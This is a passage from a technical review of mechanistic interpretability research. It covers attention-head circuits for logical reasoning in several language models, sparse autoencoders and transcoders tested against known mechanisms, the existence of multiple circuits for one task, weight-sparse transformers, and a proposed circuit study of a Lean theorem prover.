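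Attention patterns alone don't show what a head does, so the researchers tested the roles separately. They swapped the order of the two rules, which leaves the answer unchanged, and copied the keys from the swapped prompt. This should misdirect any head that finds the rule by its content, and the rule-locating heads were the most affected. They also exchanged the truth values of the two premises, which should make the answer start with L. In Mistral, copying the keys of one group of fact-processing heads moved the logits about 34% of the way to the new answer, far more than any other keys did. The decision heads' keys had little effect, but copying one decision head's query moved the logits about 28% of the way. This is consistent with the fact-processing heads supplying the information that determines where the decision heads attend.

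To test whether these heads are enough, the researchers ran the prompt about S while holding every attention head outside the circuit $C$ at its output from the prompt about M. Let $\Delta$ be the average logit of the new answer minus that of the old one. The score is

$$\mathrm{score}(C) = \frac{\Delta_C}{\Delta_{\text{unmodified}}}$$

A score of 1 means the circuit switches the answer as strongly as the full model would, and a score of −1 means the old answer remains just as strong.

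| Heads free to respond to the new question | Gemma 2 9B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Whole circuit | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Circuit without rule-locating heads | −0.97 | −1.02 |
| Circuit without mover heads | −0.40 | −0.99 |
| Circuit without fact-processing heads | 0.17 | −0.25 |
| Circuit without decision heads | −1.11 | −0.89 |

These are strong results for routing, but the circuit includes more than the table suggests. Hong and colleagues let all the MLPs run normally because MLPs don't move information between positions, so the 0.94 is for 13 heads plus every MLP in the model. When they patched the MLPs one at a time, most had an effect below 0.1, but patching them individually could miss work that several MLPs share, as they do when GPT-2 compares years.

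The test also can't detect anything the model does before it reaches the question, because the two prompts are identical up to that point. This weakens the claim that the models are "lazy" and do little with the rules and facts until they reach the question.

The task may not need much from the MLPs either. The first letter of the answer already appears in the prompt, so attention can copy it. The researchers gave the two smaller models only "or" problems, so these models never had to distinguish "or" from "and" and could usually choose the letter by finding a true premise of the relevant rule.

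Gemma 2 27B was tested on both connectives. Changing "or" to "and" in the example changes the correct first letter from K to L, because L is now the fact that determines the result. Two heads in layer 23 attend to the connective and strongly influence the decision heads. This shows a route by which the connective can affect the answer, but not how the model combines it with the truth values. The analysis of this model was also less thorough because of the computation required.

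### A small model with no MLPs

Hong and colleagues also trained transformers from scratch on a longer version of the problem, with two implications in each chain. These models had no MLPs, and the smallest one that solved every test problem had three layers with three attention heads each. Attention alone is therefore enough to apply a connective in this task.

In the second layer, the attention output at the question's variable contains a direction that encodes which kind of chain the question is about. If the chain has no connective, the third layer puts over 90% of its attention on that position, where a linear probe can already decode the answer with over 97% accuracy. If the chain has a connective, that share falls below 5%, and the heads attend to the rules and facts instead.

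The researchers tested this signal by editing it. Subtracting it on 500 questions about the simple chain made the model consistently give the correct first letter for the chain with the connective. Adding it to questions about the chain with the connective redirected the third layer's attention as expected, but over 90% of the time the model still failed to give the simple chain's first letter. It failed because the answer wasn't present where the heads were attending. On these questions, no probe at any layer or position from the question onwards could read the simple chain's answer with more than 32.7% accuracy.

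The researchers trained a probe on the residual stream after layer 2, at the final position, to predict the correct first letter. Its systematic mistakes revealed how the model handles the connective. The probe always predicted a true variable for "or" problems and a false one for "and" problems, but not necessarily one from the relevant rule. The third layer then seems to select the variable that belongs to that rule.

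To check that the model uses this partial answer, the researchers replaced its layer-2 state with the one from a prompt with the other connective, and accuracy fell from 100% to 71%. When both premises have the same truth value, the connective doesn't affect which first letters are correct, so a complete switch should lower accuracy to about 50%. The model evidently relies on this state, but possibly not on it alone. Its third layer combines steps that separate groups of heads perform in Gemma and Mistral, so a circuit from a purpose-built model may be a poor guide to the circuit in a model trained on ordinary text.

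### Stages in Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Mistral

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses problems in which the model doesn't have to search for a rule. A typical prompt gives truth values for P and Q, defines R as "not P or not Q", and ends with "R is". The model must answer True or False immediately. The benchmark covers 11 kinds of logical rule in problems of one or two steps. The researchers tested Qwen3 8B and 14B, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct.

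One experiment replaced the activations of one part of the prompt with average values, one layer at a time. Removing the facts did the most damage in early layers, removing the expression in middle layers, and removing the question in late layers. This order stayed the same when the expression came before the facts in the prompt.

They then patched between prompts that differ in a single truth value. From the early layers to the late ones, the effect was concentrated first at the truth value, then at the last token of the expression, and finally at the last token of the prompt. Any model that answers correctly would show much of this pattern, because the changed token is the only difference between the prompts before the first layer, and only the final position affects the answer after the last layer. The effect at the end of the expression is more informative, but prompts in the reversed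 order can't confirm it, because the expression then comes before the changed fact.

Less predictably, the truth values still have some influence in late layers, and this influence is larger for harder problems (an average correlation of 0.45 across models and prompt orders). The models may look up the facts again when they can't finish the calculation in one pass.

Chen and colleagues also describe three types of attention head. Splitting heads attend to the commas between parts of the prompt, transmission heads gather information at the end of each part, and fact-retrieval heads attend back to the truth values. In Qwen3 14B, when the prompt gave the facts first, removing the top 64 heads of each type lowered the probability of the correct answer minus that of the wrong one by 0.39, 0.72 and 0.74 respectively. Removing 64 heads with no assigned role raised it by 0.04. In Llama, removing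 eight heads of any type had about the same effect as removing 64, and in Mistral, removing heads with no assigned role was also harmful. The evidence for distinct roles therefore comes mainly from Qwen3.

All these analyses use only pairs in which the model answers both prompts correctly. When the facts came first, Qwen3 8B did so for about 75% of pairs, but Llama for only 38% and Mistral for only 35%. Random guessing would get both prompts right 25% of the time, so many of the pairs used for Llama and Mistral may be lucky guesses. The restriction also means the study doesn't explain the models' mistakes.

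The researchers acknowledge that what the MLPs compute is still largely unknown. Their experiments show when the MLPs matter, but not whether they encode the facts, carry out Boolean operations or combine the values at the end. This gap is more serious here than in *A Implies B* because a model evaluating "not P" must turn True into False, which it can't do by copying a token from the prompt.

### A syllogism circuit in GPT-2 Medium

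Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, studied GPT-2 Medium, a much smaller model with 345 million parameters. Their main example is "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are", which the model should complete with "C". They measured the logit of C minus the logit of B, the term that links the premises. By this measure the model was right 67% of the time.

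The phrase "all A are" has occurred once before, followed by B. Some attention heads copy this continuation, which pushes the model towards B, the wrong answer. To find what corrects this error, the researchers replaced the second B with a new letter, which breaks the link between the premises, and then restored individual activations from the intact prompt. The most important component was head 10 in layer 11. At the position of C, it attends to the second B more than to any other term and writes a vector that lowers the logit of B. Earlier heads supply the information that B has occurred twice. Later heads carry this suppression and the identity of C to the final position, and the prediction changes from B to C.

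The circuit passed tests of necessity and sufficiency on symbolic arguments. Replacing its heads' outputs with their averages reduced performance, and keeping only its heads, with all others averaged, restored the full logit difference. The circuit also worked with numbers instead of letters and with "each" instead of "all". But these tests removed only attention heads, so the MLPs could again contribute.

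Kim and colleagues describe the mechanism as error correction rather than the application of an abstract rule. The circuit might only be tracking repetition. A possible test is "All A are B. Some B are C. Therefore, all A are", which has the same sequence of letters but can no longer be validly completed with C, only with B. If the same heads still moved the prediction to C, they would be responding to the repeated term rather than to the validity of the argument.

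In arguments with everyday content, the circuit was necessary whether the premises were true, such as "All men are humans", or false, such as "All people are blond". Keeping only the circuit largely restored performance on the true premises but not on the false ones, so other heads must contribute there. Changing the subject of the argument shouldn't affect the choice between the other two terms. With letters it had almost no effect on average, but with words it reduced the logit difference by 0.66, although this varied widely between prompts. The researchers take this as a sign that knowledge from training interferes with the symbolic mechanism.

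The circuit was tested on all 15 unconditionally valid forms of syllogism, and it was necessary and sufficient for the four on which GPT-2 Medium scored at least 60%. On three forms with negative premises, the model scored below 10%. Models with similar-looking circuits can differ widely in accuracy. Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B both showed the same general pattern of suppression, but they scored 99% and 30% respectively on symbolic arguments. Pythia-70M, the model in the agreement study, scored 19% and showed no stable pattern.

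### Why the question is missing from an attribution graph

Head circuits show how information reaches the position where the model uses it, but they don't explain what the MLPs compute. Attribution graphs describe that computation but usually take the attention weights as given.

Suppose a rule-locating head puts 85% of its attention on the rule for M when the question is about M, and 5% when it is about S. An attribution graph for the first question could contain an edge from a "rule concludes M" feature to a later feature, carried by this head. The edge exists only because the question is about M, but the graph has no link to represent this, so it omits the operation that selects the rule. Switching off a "question asks about M" feature would not change the head's attention in a replacement model with frozen attention, whereas in the original model the head might attend elsewhere and the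 model might use the wrong rule.

One remedy is to attribute the attention scores themselves to features. Ignoring normalisation, the score before the softmax is $x_t^T W_{QK}\,x_s$, where the matrix $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key weights. If each residual vector is a sum of feature directions $d_i$ with activations $z_i$, plus an error, then

$$x_t^T W_{QK}\,x_s = \sum_{i,j} z_i(t)\,z_j(s)\,\left(d_i^T W_{QK}\,d_j\right) + \text{terms involving errors}$$

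Each term in the sum belongs to a pair of features, one at the reading position and one at the source. Suppose "question asks about M" has activation 3, "rule concludes M" has activation 2, and the product of their directions through $W_{QK}$ is 0.5. The pair then adds 3 × 2 × 0.5 = 3 to the score for that rule. If the corresponding product for "rule concludes S" is 0.02, with the same activations, the other rule gets 0.12. If these were the only two positions, the head would put about 95% of its attention on the rule for M because of the first pair's larger contribution.

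The number of terms is a practical problem, because with 100 active features at each position, a single head has 10,000 feature pairs for every two positions. A high score also doesn't guarantee much attention, because after the softmax, attention depends on how high the score is relative to those of all other positions. Decomposing the difference between two scores, here 2.88, is therefore better than decomposing either score alone.

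There are also many heads to explain. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* that dozens of attention components can contribute to a single edge in an attribution graph. They cite Kamath and colleagues (2025) on the difficulty of attributing effects along so many paths.

### Training a model to use less attention

Draye and colleagues reduce the number of paths by changing the model. They add a gate $g_{t,s}$ to every attention link, which is either open (1) or closed (0):

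$$\text{output}_t = \sum_{s \le t} g_{t,s}\,\alpha_{t,s}\,v_s, \qquad P(g_{t,s} = 1) = \mathrm{sigmoid}(q_t \cdot k_s)$$

They then continue training an existing model to minimise the expected number of open gates while keeping its prediction loss below a chosen limit. Training automatically gives more weight to closing gates when the loss is below the limit, and to prediction when it is above.

GPT-2 small kept only 0.22% of its attention links, or fewer than ten per head on a 64-token text, and its loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo kept 0.44%, and its loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. Circuits in the sparse models needed up to four times fewer attention heads and up to 100 times fewer edges to account for 90% of the model's preference for the correct answer. With cross-layer transcoders, the researchers also found it much easier to identify which heads carry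 a given edge.

The method requires fine-tuning a trained model, which Barez and colleagues list as its main limitation, and the resulting circuit describes the fine-tuned model rather than the original. Similar average loss doesn't show that the two models work in the same way, and a small average increase could hide a larger one on rare tasks such as logic. This matters less to a researcher who trains a small model for the purpose and can study the sparse version itself. Sparsity also shows where a head attends but not why, so it is best used to make the pairwise attribution of scores manageable.

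### Probes that find traces of forward chaining

A probe can look for the intermediate conclusions in a longer deduction. Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, trained transformers to decide whether a statement follows from a set of facts and rules, without writing out any steps. Each rule has one to three premises, and the training problems need up to six rounds of inference. Every token of the problem can attend to every other, including later ones, unlike in an ordinary language model.

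The obvious algorithm is forward chaining, which applies the rules to the known facts, adds the conclusions to the facts, and repeats. Given K and the rules K→L, L→M, M→N and N→O, it derives L, M, N and O in four rounds. A rival algorithm, which Vompa and Tammet call rule synthesis, combines the rules first. One round produces K→M, L→N and M→O, and a second produces K→O, which proves O directly from K, so the model never needs to mark L, M or N as proved. For chains like this, the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the chain's length.

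The researchers rotated each layer's activations to line up with the model's output space, then used a linear probe that needs no training to read whether each statement in the problem was provable. The more layers a model had, up to 128, the better the probe agreed with a logic solver, including on intermediate statements. This favours forward chaining over rule synthesis, which gives no reason to expect intermediate statements to become readable.

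Other results are harder to explain with a single algorithm. In an 8-layer model, when every rule had one premise, the probe assigned high confidence to the final answer after about as many layers as rule synthesis would need (three for a problem of depth 6). When every rule had three premises, it took as many layers as forward chaining would need (six for the same depth). The model may use both algorithms. The researchers also cannot explain why performance kept improving with far more layers than forward chaining requires.

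A circuit experiment on the chain from K to O could test whether the model uses these intermediate conclusions. Before the model has derived N, a researcher would change the state of M from "provable" to "not provable" along the probe's direction, at every token where M occurs. The edit would have to persist through the later layers, because otherwise the model could derive M again from L. If the model uses forward chaining, N and then O should stop being provable and the answer should change, but if it has already formed the rule K→O, the answer should stay the same.

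The same edit should not change the answer if the problem contains a second proof of O that avoids M, or if the edit begins after the model has derived N. An equally large edit to an unrelated provable statement should not change the answer either. If these predictions held, the researcher could look for the heads that carry M's status to the rule M→N, and for the MLP feature that marks N as proved. For a rule with two premises, that feature should become active only when both premises are provable, and switching it off should block that rule without affecting the others.

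## Small models with a known mechanism: do the methods recover it?

Vompa and Tammet could check every answer their transformers gave against a logic solver, but they still couldn't determine which algorithm the models used. This is even harder for ordinary language models, where nobody knows the true circuit for any behaviour. A researcher can test the predictions of a plausible graph but can't compare the graph with the true circuit. Faithfulness is only a substitute for that comparison, because a circuit that works in isolation may not be the one the model normally relies on.

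Researchers who generate a model's training data know the rule behind the data, but they don't necessarily know how the model computes it. Different models may follow the same rule in different ways, as the clock and pizza networks do for modular addition. To know the computation, researchers have to build the model so that its parts have a known form, or skip the model and construct activations from a chosen list of features.

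### Features that track a grammar

In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on three artificial languages. Dyck-2 consists of correctly matched brackets of two types. Expr consists of arithmetic expressions in prefix notation, where each operator comes before its operands. The third is a fragment of English with simple subject-verb-object sentences. Each model had two layers and a 128-dimensional residual stream, and more than 99% of the strings it generated were valid. The researchers trained SAEs on the first layer's output.

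The grammars show what a model has to track. In Expr, this is the number of expressions still missing. The count starts at 1, an operator with $k$ operands adds $k - 1$, and a digit subtracts 1. After a two-operand operator and one digit, the count is $1 + 1 - 1 = 1$, so exactly one more expression will complete the string.

The SAEs contained a feature that was active only when this counter equalled 1. For Dyck-2, one feature was active above a certain bracket depth, and others matched opening brackets with their closing partners. For English, there was a feature for each part of speech. All of these features came from TopK SAEs, while SAEs with an L1 penalty consistently failed to give interpretable ones. When the researchers replaced the activations with reconstructions from TopK SAEs without normalisation, the models still produced valid strings 99.9% of the time on Expr, 92% on English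 and 49% on Dyck-2. The figures for L1 SAEs were 33%, 0.3% and 0.01%.

The researchers then tested whether the features affected the output. They gave the Expr model an unfinished string and held the counter feature at its maximum, at zero, or at the negative of its maximum. If the feature affected the output, one of the extremes should have made the model write a single expression and stop. In the examples they report, the model wrote four expressions when four were missing and eight when eight were missing, whatever the feature's value. Holding the adjective feature at various values had essentially no effect on the parts of speech in the generated text.

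Like a successful probe, these features read a variable accurately without controlling anything. The SAE may have found a by-product of the real counter, or the model may hold a second copy, since the second layer could count the operators and digits again. We can't determine which explanation is right from the grammar. The result is stronger evidence against labelling features by what activates them than against feature circuits, because Menon and colleagues picked features by correlation. Marks and colleagues' procedure starts from estimated effects, so it would have left these features out.

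As a remedy, Menon and colleagues added a term to the SAE's training loss. Let $g$ be the function from feature activations to the model's logits, and let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be the feature activations for two tokens in the same string, chosen to be close together. For a random $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, the term is

$$\left\lVert g(\lambda z_1 + (1-\lambda) z_2) - \left[\lambda\, g(z_1) + (1-\lambda)\, g(z_2)\right] \right\rVert^2$$

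up to a constant. If the logit for some noun is 2 at one token and 6 at the other, then features halfway between should give 4. With this term, features for adjectives, verbs and adverbs had the predicted effects on the output, although the sentences quickly became ungrammatical as the effects grew.

It found no such features for Dyck-2 or Expr, the two languages that most resemble formal reasoning. The term rewards features whose effect on the logits is roughly linear. This suits adjectives, because only a noun can follow an adjective in this grammar, but the next symbol in a bracket string depends on a count that attention has to gather from earlier positions.

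### Hidden states and untrained models

A hidden Markov model allows a more exact version of the same test. It is a random process that moves between hidden states with fixed probabilities and emits one visible symbol at each step. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) trained two-layer transformers on the output of a process with four hidden states and six possible symbols. From the first state, for example, the process stays put with probability 0.7, moves to the second state with probability 0.2 and to the third with probability 0.1.

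He estimated the transition probabilities by sorting the transformer's activations into four clusters, matching the clusters to the hidden states, and counting how often one cluster followed another. The table reports the divergence of these estimates from the true probabilities (lower is better) for processes whose symbols reveal the state more or less clearly. The first state emits its most common symbol 78% of the time in the easy version, 45% in the medium version and 24% in the hard one.

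| Version | Trained model | SAE features of trained model | Untrained model | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.114 | 0.117 | 0.120 | 0.379 |
| Medium | 0.221 | 0.258 | 0.271 | 0.355 |
| Hard | 0.360 | 0.416 | 0.350 | 0.367 |

The SAE never improved the estimate and made it worse in the medium and hard versions. This is weak evidence against SAEs in general, because the study used only one configuration, with 128 features and two passes through the training data.

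In the easy version, a linear probe for the best possible guess about the hidden state explained 92.5% of the variance in the trained model and about as much in the untrained one, which had random weights. Recent symbols are almost enough to identify the state, and even a random network passes them on. Training clearly helped only in the medium version. The clusters in that model matter to its predictions, because replacing an activation with one from the same cluster barely changed the output (a divergence of 0.007), while using one from a different cluster changed it about ten times as much (0.080).

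In the hard version, the trained model did no better than chance. Abdullah X suggests that it may use a smoother representation without four distinct regions, which would show how a discrete rule can produce a continuous mechanism. A simpler explanation is that these models may have learned almost nothing about the hidden states. He stopped training once a model's loss was within 0.02 nats per token of the optimum. According to the symbol probabilities he lists, even perfect knowledge of the hidden state would improve the loss by less than that over always predicting the symbols' overall frequencies, so a model that ignored its input could have met the target.

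### Recovering neurons from a sparse MLP

To get an answer key for the computation itself, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, built a five-layer language model in which only a few MLP neurons can be active at once:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = V_{out}\,\mathrm{TopK}(\mathrm{ReLU}(V_{in}x))$$

Their main model has 8,192 neurons per layer, and the TopK step keeps the eight most active. The MLP's output is therefore exactly a sum of eight known vectors, each multiplied by its neuron's activation, which is the structure SAEs and transcoders assume. The neurons are also much easier to interpret than those of an ordinary model. Given a description of a neuron, a language model was right 87% of the time about which texts activate it, compared with 61% for neurons in an ordinary transformer with about the same loss.

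The researchers trained an SAE on the output of the middle layer's MLP and a transcoder for the same MLP, giving each the correct number of features and the correct number of active ones. For each neuron's true output vector $v_i$, they found the most similar learned vector $r_j$ and averaged over the $N$ neurons:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_j \cos(v_i, r_j)$$

The transcoder's error was 0.010 of the output's variance, compared with 0.038 for the SAE, and its average similarity to the true vectors was 0.709, compared with 0.465. An SAE can use any directions that reconstruct the outputs well, but a transcoder must also predict from the input which vectors are present, and this seems to rule out many incorrect directions.

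The transcoder had an advantage because it had the same form as the MLP. But it also did better with different numbers of active features and with other sparsity rules, so the match in form doesn't explain the whole difference.

A similarity of 0.709, or an angle of about 45 degrees, is still far from recovery. By comparison, the best match among 8,192 random directions in this 256-dimensional space would score about 0.24. The average may combine neurons that the transcoder recovered well with neurons that it missed. Either way, the transcoder reproduced 99% of the variance in the MLP's output without finding all of the MLP's parts, under conditions far more favourable than those in any real language model. The test covers one layer of a model trained on children's stories, so it doesn't show how well transcoders recover arithmetic or logic.

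### Scores that nearly random features can match

Many of the same researchers ran a similar test without a language model in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026). They generated artificial activations from 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. They then trained four types of SAE whose number of features and sparsity matched the data.

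When all the features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, which fixes the average number of active features over a batch instead of the number on each input, recovered only 3 of the 3,200, even though it explained about 67% of the variance. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, TopK recovered 43% and the other types between 7% and 9%, though all four types explained about 71% of the variance. The SAEs mainly found the most common features, so in reasoning tasks they may miss an important intermediate value that occurs on few inputs.

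For real activations, from Gemma 2 2B, there was no answer key. The researchers instead compared ordinary SAEs with SAEs whose feature directions had to stay near their random starting points (a cosine similarity of at least 0.8). These restricted SAEs scored almost as well:

| Measure | Ordinary SAE | Restricted SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of feature descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
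| Accuracy of a probe on a single feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Success at editing one fact and leaving related facts alone | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The restricted SAEs are only partly random. A direction with similarity 0.8 to its starting point can be written as $0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$, where $r$ is the random start and $u$ is learned in training and can be any direction perpendicular to $r$. Its similarity to $u$ is 0.6, while two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Training also determined when each feature is active. When the directions were completely frozen, the explained variance fell to 0.58 and the editing score to around 0.6, but the probing score hardly changed. Korznikov and colleagues present the result as a criticism of the measures, not of SAEs.

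*Sanity Checks* didn't test transcoders, and none of its four measures concerns the links between features. A circuit that correctly predicts how one feature will affect another has passed a different kind of test. But the paper's editing score does involve intervening on the model, so a successful intervention alone doesn't prove that a feature is one of the model's own units.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports that, in many settings, SAEs trained on Pythia models with random weights got similar interpretability and reconstruction scores to SAEs trained on the real models. One possible reason is that a random network's hidden states still carry information about its input. An untrained copy of the model is therefore as useful a control for SAE features as it is for probes.

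### One task, many circuits

Even when the neurons are known and readable, a behaviour may not have a single circuit. In the Sparse Transformer, three neurons were enough to give "mirror" 96% of its normal probability after "She brushed her hair and looked in the". Removing those three still left 90% of the probability, so other neurons can evidently produce the same answer.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, deliberately searched for such alternatives. Their main task was indirect object identification, the choice between two names, in GPT-2 small. They gave each of the roughly 32,500 connections between attention heads and MLPs a switch that set it to zero when off, and trained the switches to keep the answers right with as few connections as possible. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections.

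This produced two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that both got every answer right. They shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of the distinct connections in the two circuits. Across 20 searches, just 11 connections appeared in every circuit. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model has no unique mechanism for the task and that no component is indispensable.

The evidence supports the claim about uniqueness better than the claim that there is no common core. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46 connections, so an overlap of 96 is about twice the chance level. Twenty random sets would almost certainly have no connections in common. The 11 shared connections alone gave over 90% accuracy, and a chain of three, running from the input through the first MLP and one attention head to the output, gave 86.7%. Removing those three from the other circuits cut their average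 accuracy to 52.3%, close to guessing. However, when the researchers searched separately for each order of the names, they found good circuits that used none of the three.

Chen and colleagues explain the variety by superposition and simple arithmetic. Suppose four connections add 3, 1, 2 and 2 to the logit of the correct name relative to the wrong one. The first two add up to 4, and so do the last two. With thousands of connections, a huge number of combinations give nearly the same total. The researchers prove a version of this, assuming the model is approximately linear around its current state.

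The best reply is that the search accepts too many circuits. Zeroing 96% of the connections puts GPT-2 in a state it never reaches in normal use, so training the switches may build a new circuit for the task instead of finding the one GPT-2 normally uses. The search also checks only which name scores higher, not the rest of the output. The paper's own results support this reply. With another method, Edge Pruning, the two least similar circuits shared 6.4% of their combined connections when the search was based only on getting the right answer. The figure was 34% when the circuits had to match the model's whole output distribution. The stricter test narrows the range of acceptable circuits but still allows more than one.

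Some of the variety may come from treating several tasks as one. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) took circuits found on one version of a task and tested them on other versions. The circuits were faithful in fewer than half of the pairs. The two orders of names in the GPT-2 study could be an example of separate tasks treated as one.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) shows by example that different tests can also produce different circuits for the same known mechanism. Suppose a feature is active only when inputs A and B are both active. Corrupting either input alone switches the feature off, so a test that corrupts one input at a time finds both. Restoring either input alone in a fully corrupted run leaves the feature off, so a test that restores one input at a time finds neither. If either input were enough to activate the feature, the results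 would be reversed.

The disagreement Li and Subramani found between attribution methods for neurons also occurs for whole heads and MLPs. Two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by only 23%, while one of those methods gave circuits for two different tasks that overlapped by 56%. A researcher who finds a feature circuit should therefore repeat the search with another method before calling any feature essential. A more convincing test would be to find an input on which the candidate circuits predict different answers and check which answer the model gives.

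### Training a model to have small circuits

Researchers can train a model whose circuits are easy to find, instead of recovering circuits from an ordinary one. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix of a transformer and set the rest to zero. They kept all the weights at first, then gradually fewer, until about one in a thousand remained in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which discourages the model from spreading a concept over many neurons.

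The researchers trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that kept the loss below a target, replacing the activations of all other nodes with their averages over the training data. The resulting circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits in ordinary models with the same overall loss. Removing only the circuit's nodes severely damaged performance. Every connection is one of the model's own weights, so the method needs no transcoder or error node.

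One task was to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. In the first MLP, one neuron detects any opening quotation mark and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the detector to find the opening mark and copies its type to the final position.

The circuit for closing nested lists is more revealing because it can be used to predict the model's mistakes. The model must write either one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head detects whether the average is above the threshold for a nested list. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, so the model correctly closes both. If the same list grows to 40 tokens, the average drops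 to 0.05, and the predicted mistake is that the model closes only one.

Gao and colleagues confirmed that the full model makes this mistake on long lists. They also got it to close two brackets on a flat list by putting unmatched brackets in a comment before the list. Menon and colleagues made no such predictions from the features they found for bracket depth. Ordinary models of similar ability also made the long-list mistake. These models may use the same averaging method, but they could fail on long lists for other reasons.

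Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. For a given total number of weights, making a model sparser gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Larger models improve this trade-off, but the researchers haven't managed to keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

The clearest circuits are also the simplest. The researchers chose three to examine by hand, partly because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. The parts of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses 9 of them. The main parts of the bracket circuit have 283 connections, and the researchers doubt that anyone could trace that circuit without already knowing the task. In more complex tasks, concepts are still spread over several nodes that also do other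 things.

A sparse model's circuit also explains only the sparse model. Gao and colleagues therefore trained a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary (dense) model, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two at each layer. They changed the quotation-type node in the sparse model, translated the change, and applied it to the dense model, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar experiment on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. Both experiments used a dense model with only four layers.

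## A small Lean prover: from a probe to a tested circuit

The bracket circuit in Gao and colleagues' sparse model was persuasive because it predicted the model's mistakes. Formal proofs allow equally exact predictions, because a program can check every proof a model writes, including those it writes after a researcher has edited its activations. Lean is well suited to this, but published work on Lean and language models has not identified a circuit, so this section describes a proposed study instead of a completed one.

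### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language and a proof assistant. It treats each proposition as a type and each proof as an expression, or term, of that type. A proof of P → Q ("P implies Q") is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. Suppose a user wants to prove Q from three hypotheses. Lean displays this as a proof state:

```
h1 : P → Q
h2 : R → Q
hp : P
⊢ Q
```

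Here h1 is a proof of P → Q, h2 is a proof of R → Q, and hp is a proof of P. The last line is the goal. Since h1 is a function and hp is a valid input for it, the term "h1 hp" is a proof of Q. The user can therefore write "exact h1 hp", which offers that term as a complete proof of the goal. Lean would reject "exact h2 hp", because h2 needs a proof of R.

"Exact" and "apply" are tactics, commands that change the proof state. Here, "apply h1" replaces the goal Q with the goal P, and "exact hp" then finishes the proof. *Translating Informal Proofs into Formal Proofs Using a Chain of States* (2025) contrasts such tactic-based proofs with term-based proofs, in which the user writes the whole term. Both produce a proof term, which Lean generates in the background when tactics are used, according to *ProofBridge* (2025). A small, trusted part of Lean called the kernel then checks the term, so a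 faulty tactic can't make an invalid proof pass.

A language model can write such proofs one tactic at a time. *Proof Artifact Co-training for Theorem Proving with Language Models* (2021) trained models to predict the next tactic from a proof state. The kernel checks whether a proof is valid, but not how the model found it. On a balanced set of problems like the one above, a model that always chose h1 would still be right half the time.

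### Steering a prover with one direction

Kirtania and Iyer (2025), in *Steering Language Models for Theorem Proving*, changed the activations of three 7-billion-parameter provers: Llemma, InternLM2 and InternLM2.5-StepProver. They collected about 7,400 pairs of prompts, each pair covering one proof step with and without an explanation in ordinary language. Each layer's steering vector was the difference between the average last-token activations for the two kinds of prompt. During proof generation, the researchers added 0.8 times this vector to the residual stream at a few late layers, where the two kinds of prompt had clearly different activations.

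On the 244 test theorems of miniF2F, a benchmark of competition problems, steering raised the share proved from 26.6% to 28.1% for Llemma (about 4 theorems), from 28.7% to 32.4% for InternLM2 (about 9), and from 48.2% to 66.4% for StepProver. On the 657 Lean problems of the harder PutnamBench, steering raised the number StepProver proved from 6 to 7 and left InternLM2's at 4.

The large gain for StepProver may not show that steering improved the model. A breakdown by proof length lists 128 proofs without steering, 128 with steering, and a "total" of 162, which is 66.4% of 244. If that total combines theorems proved with and without steering, the steered model was no better on its own, and the extra proofs came from making two different sets of attempts. A fair comparison would give the unsteered model the same number of additional attempts.

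Even a clear gain wouldn't establish a circuit. The vector distinguishes prompts that contain English explanations from those that don't, so it doesn't represent a logical fact such as "P is available". The experiment also doesn't identify which components normally write this direction or which ones read it.

### Matching statements across proof assistants

In *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching*, Yang, Meng and colleagues (2026) used SAE features for a different task, matching the same problem across proof assistants. They took miniF2F problems written in Lean 4 and searched for the same problems in Isabelle, HOL Light and Metamath. They removed names, comments and proofs so that problems could be matched only by their mathematical content.

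Their method, SAE-IDF, runs each statement through Gemma 2 9B, encodes every token's activation at layer 20 with an SAE, and averages the feature activations over the statement. It then multiplies each feature $f$ by a weight that favours rare features:

$$\mathrm{idf}_f = \log\frac{N}{1 + n_f}$$

Here $N$ is the number of statements and $n_f$ is the number on which the feature is active. Among 500 statements, a feature active on 4 gets a weight of about 4.6, while one active on 499 gets zero. The method picks the statement whose weighted features have the highest cosine similarity to those of the original.

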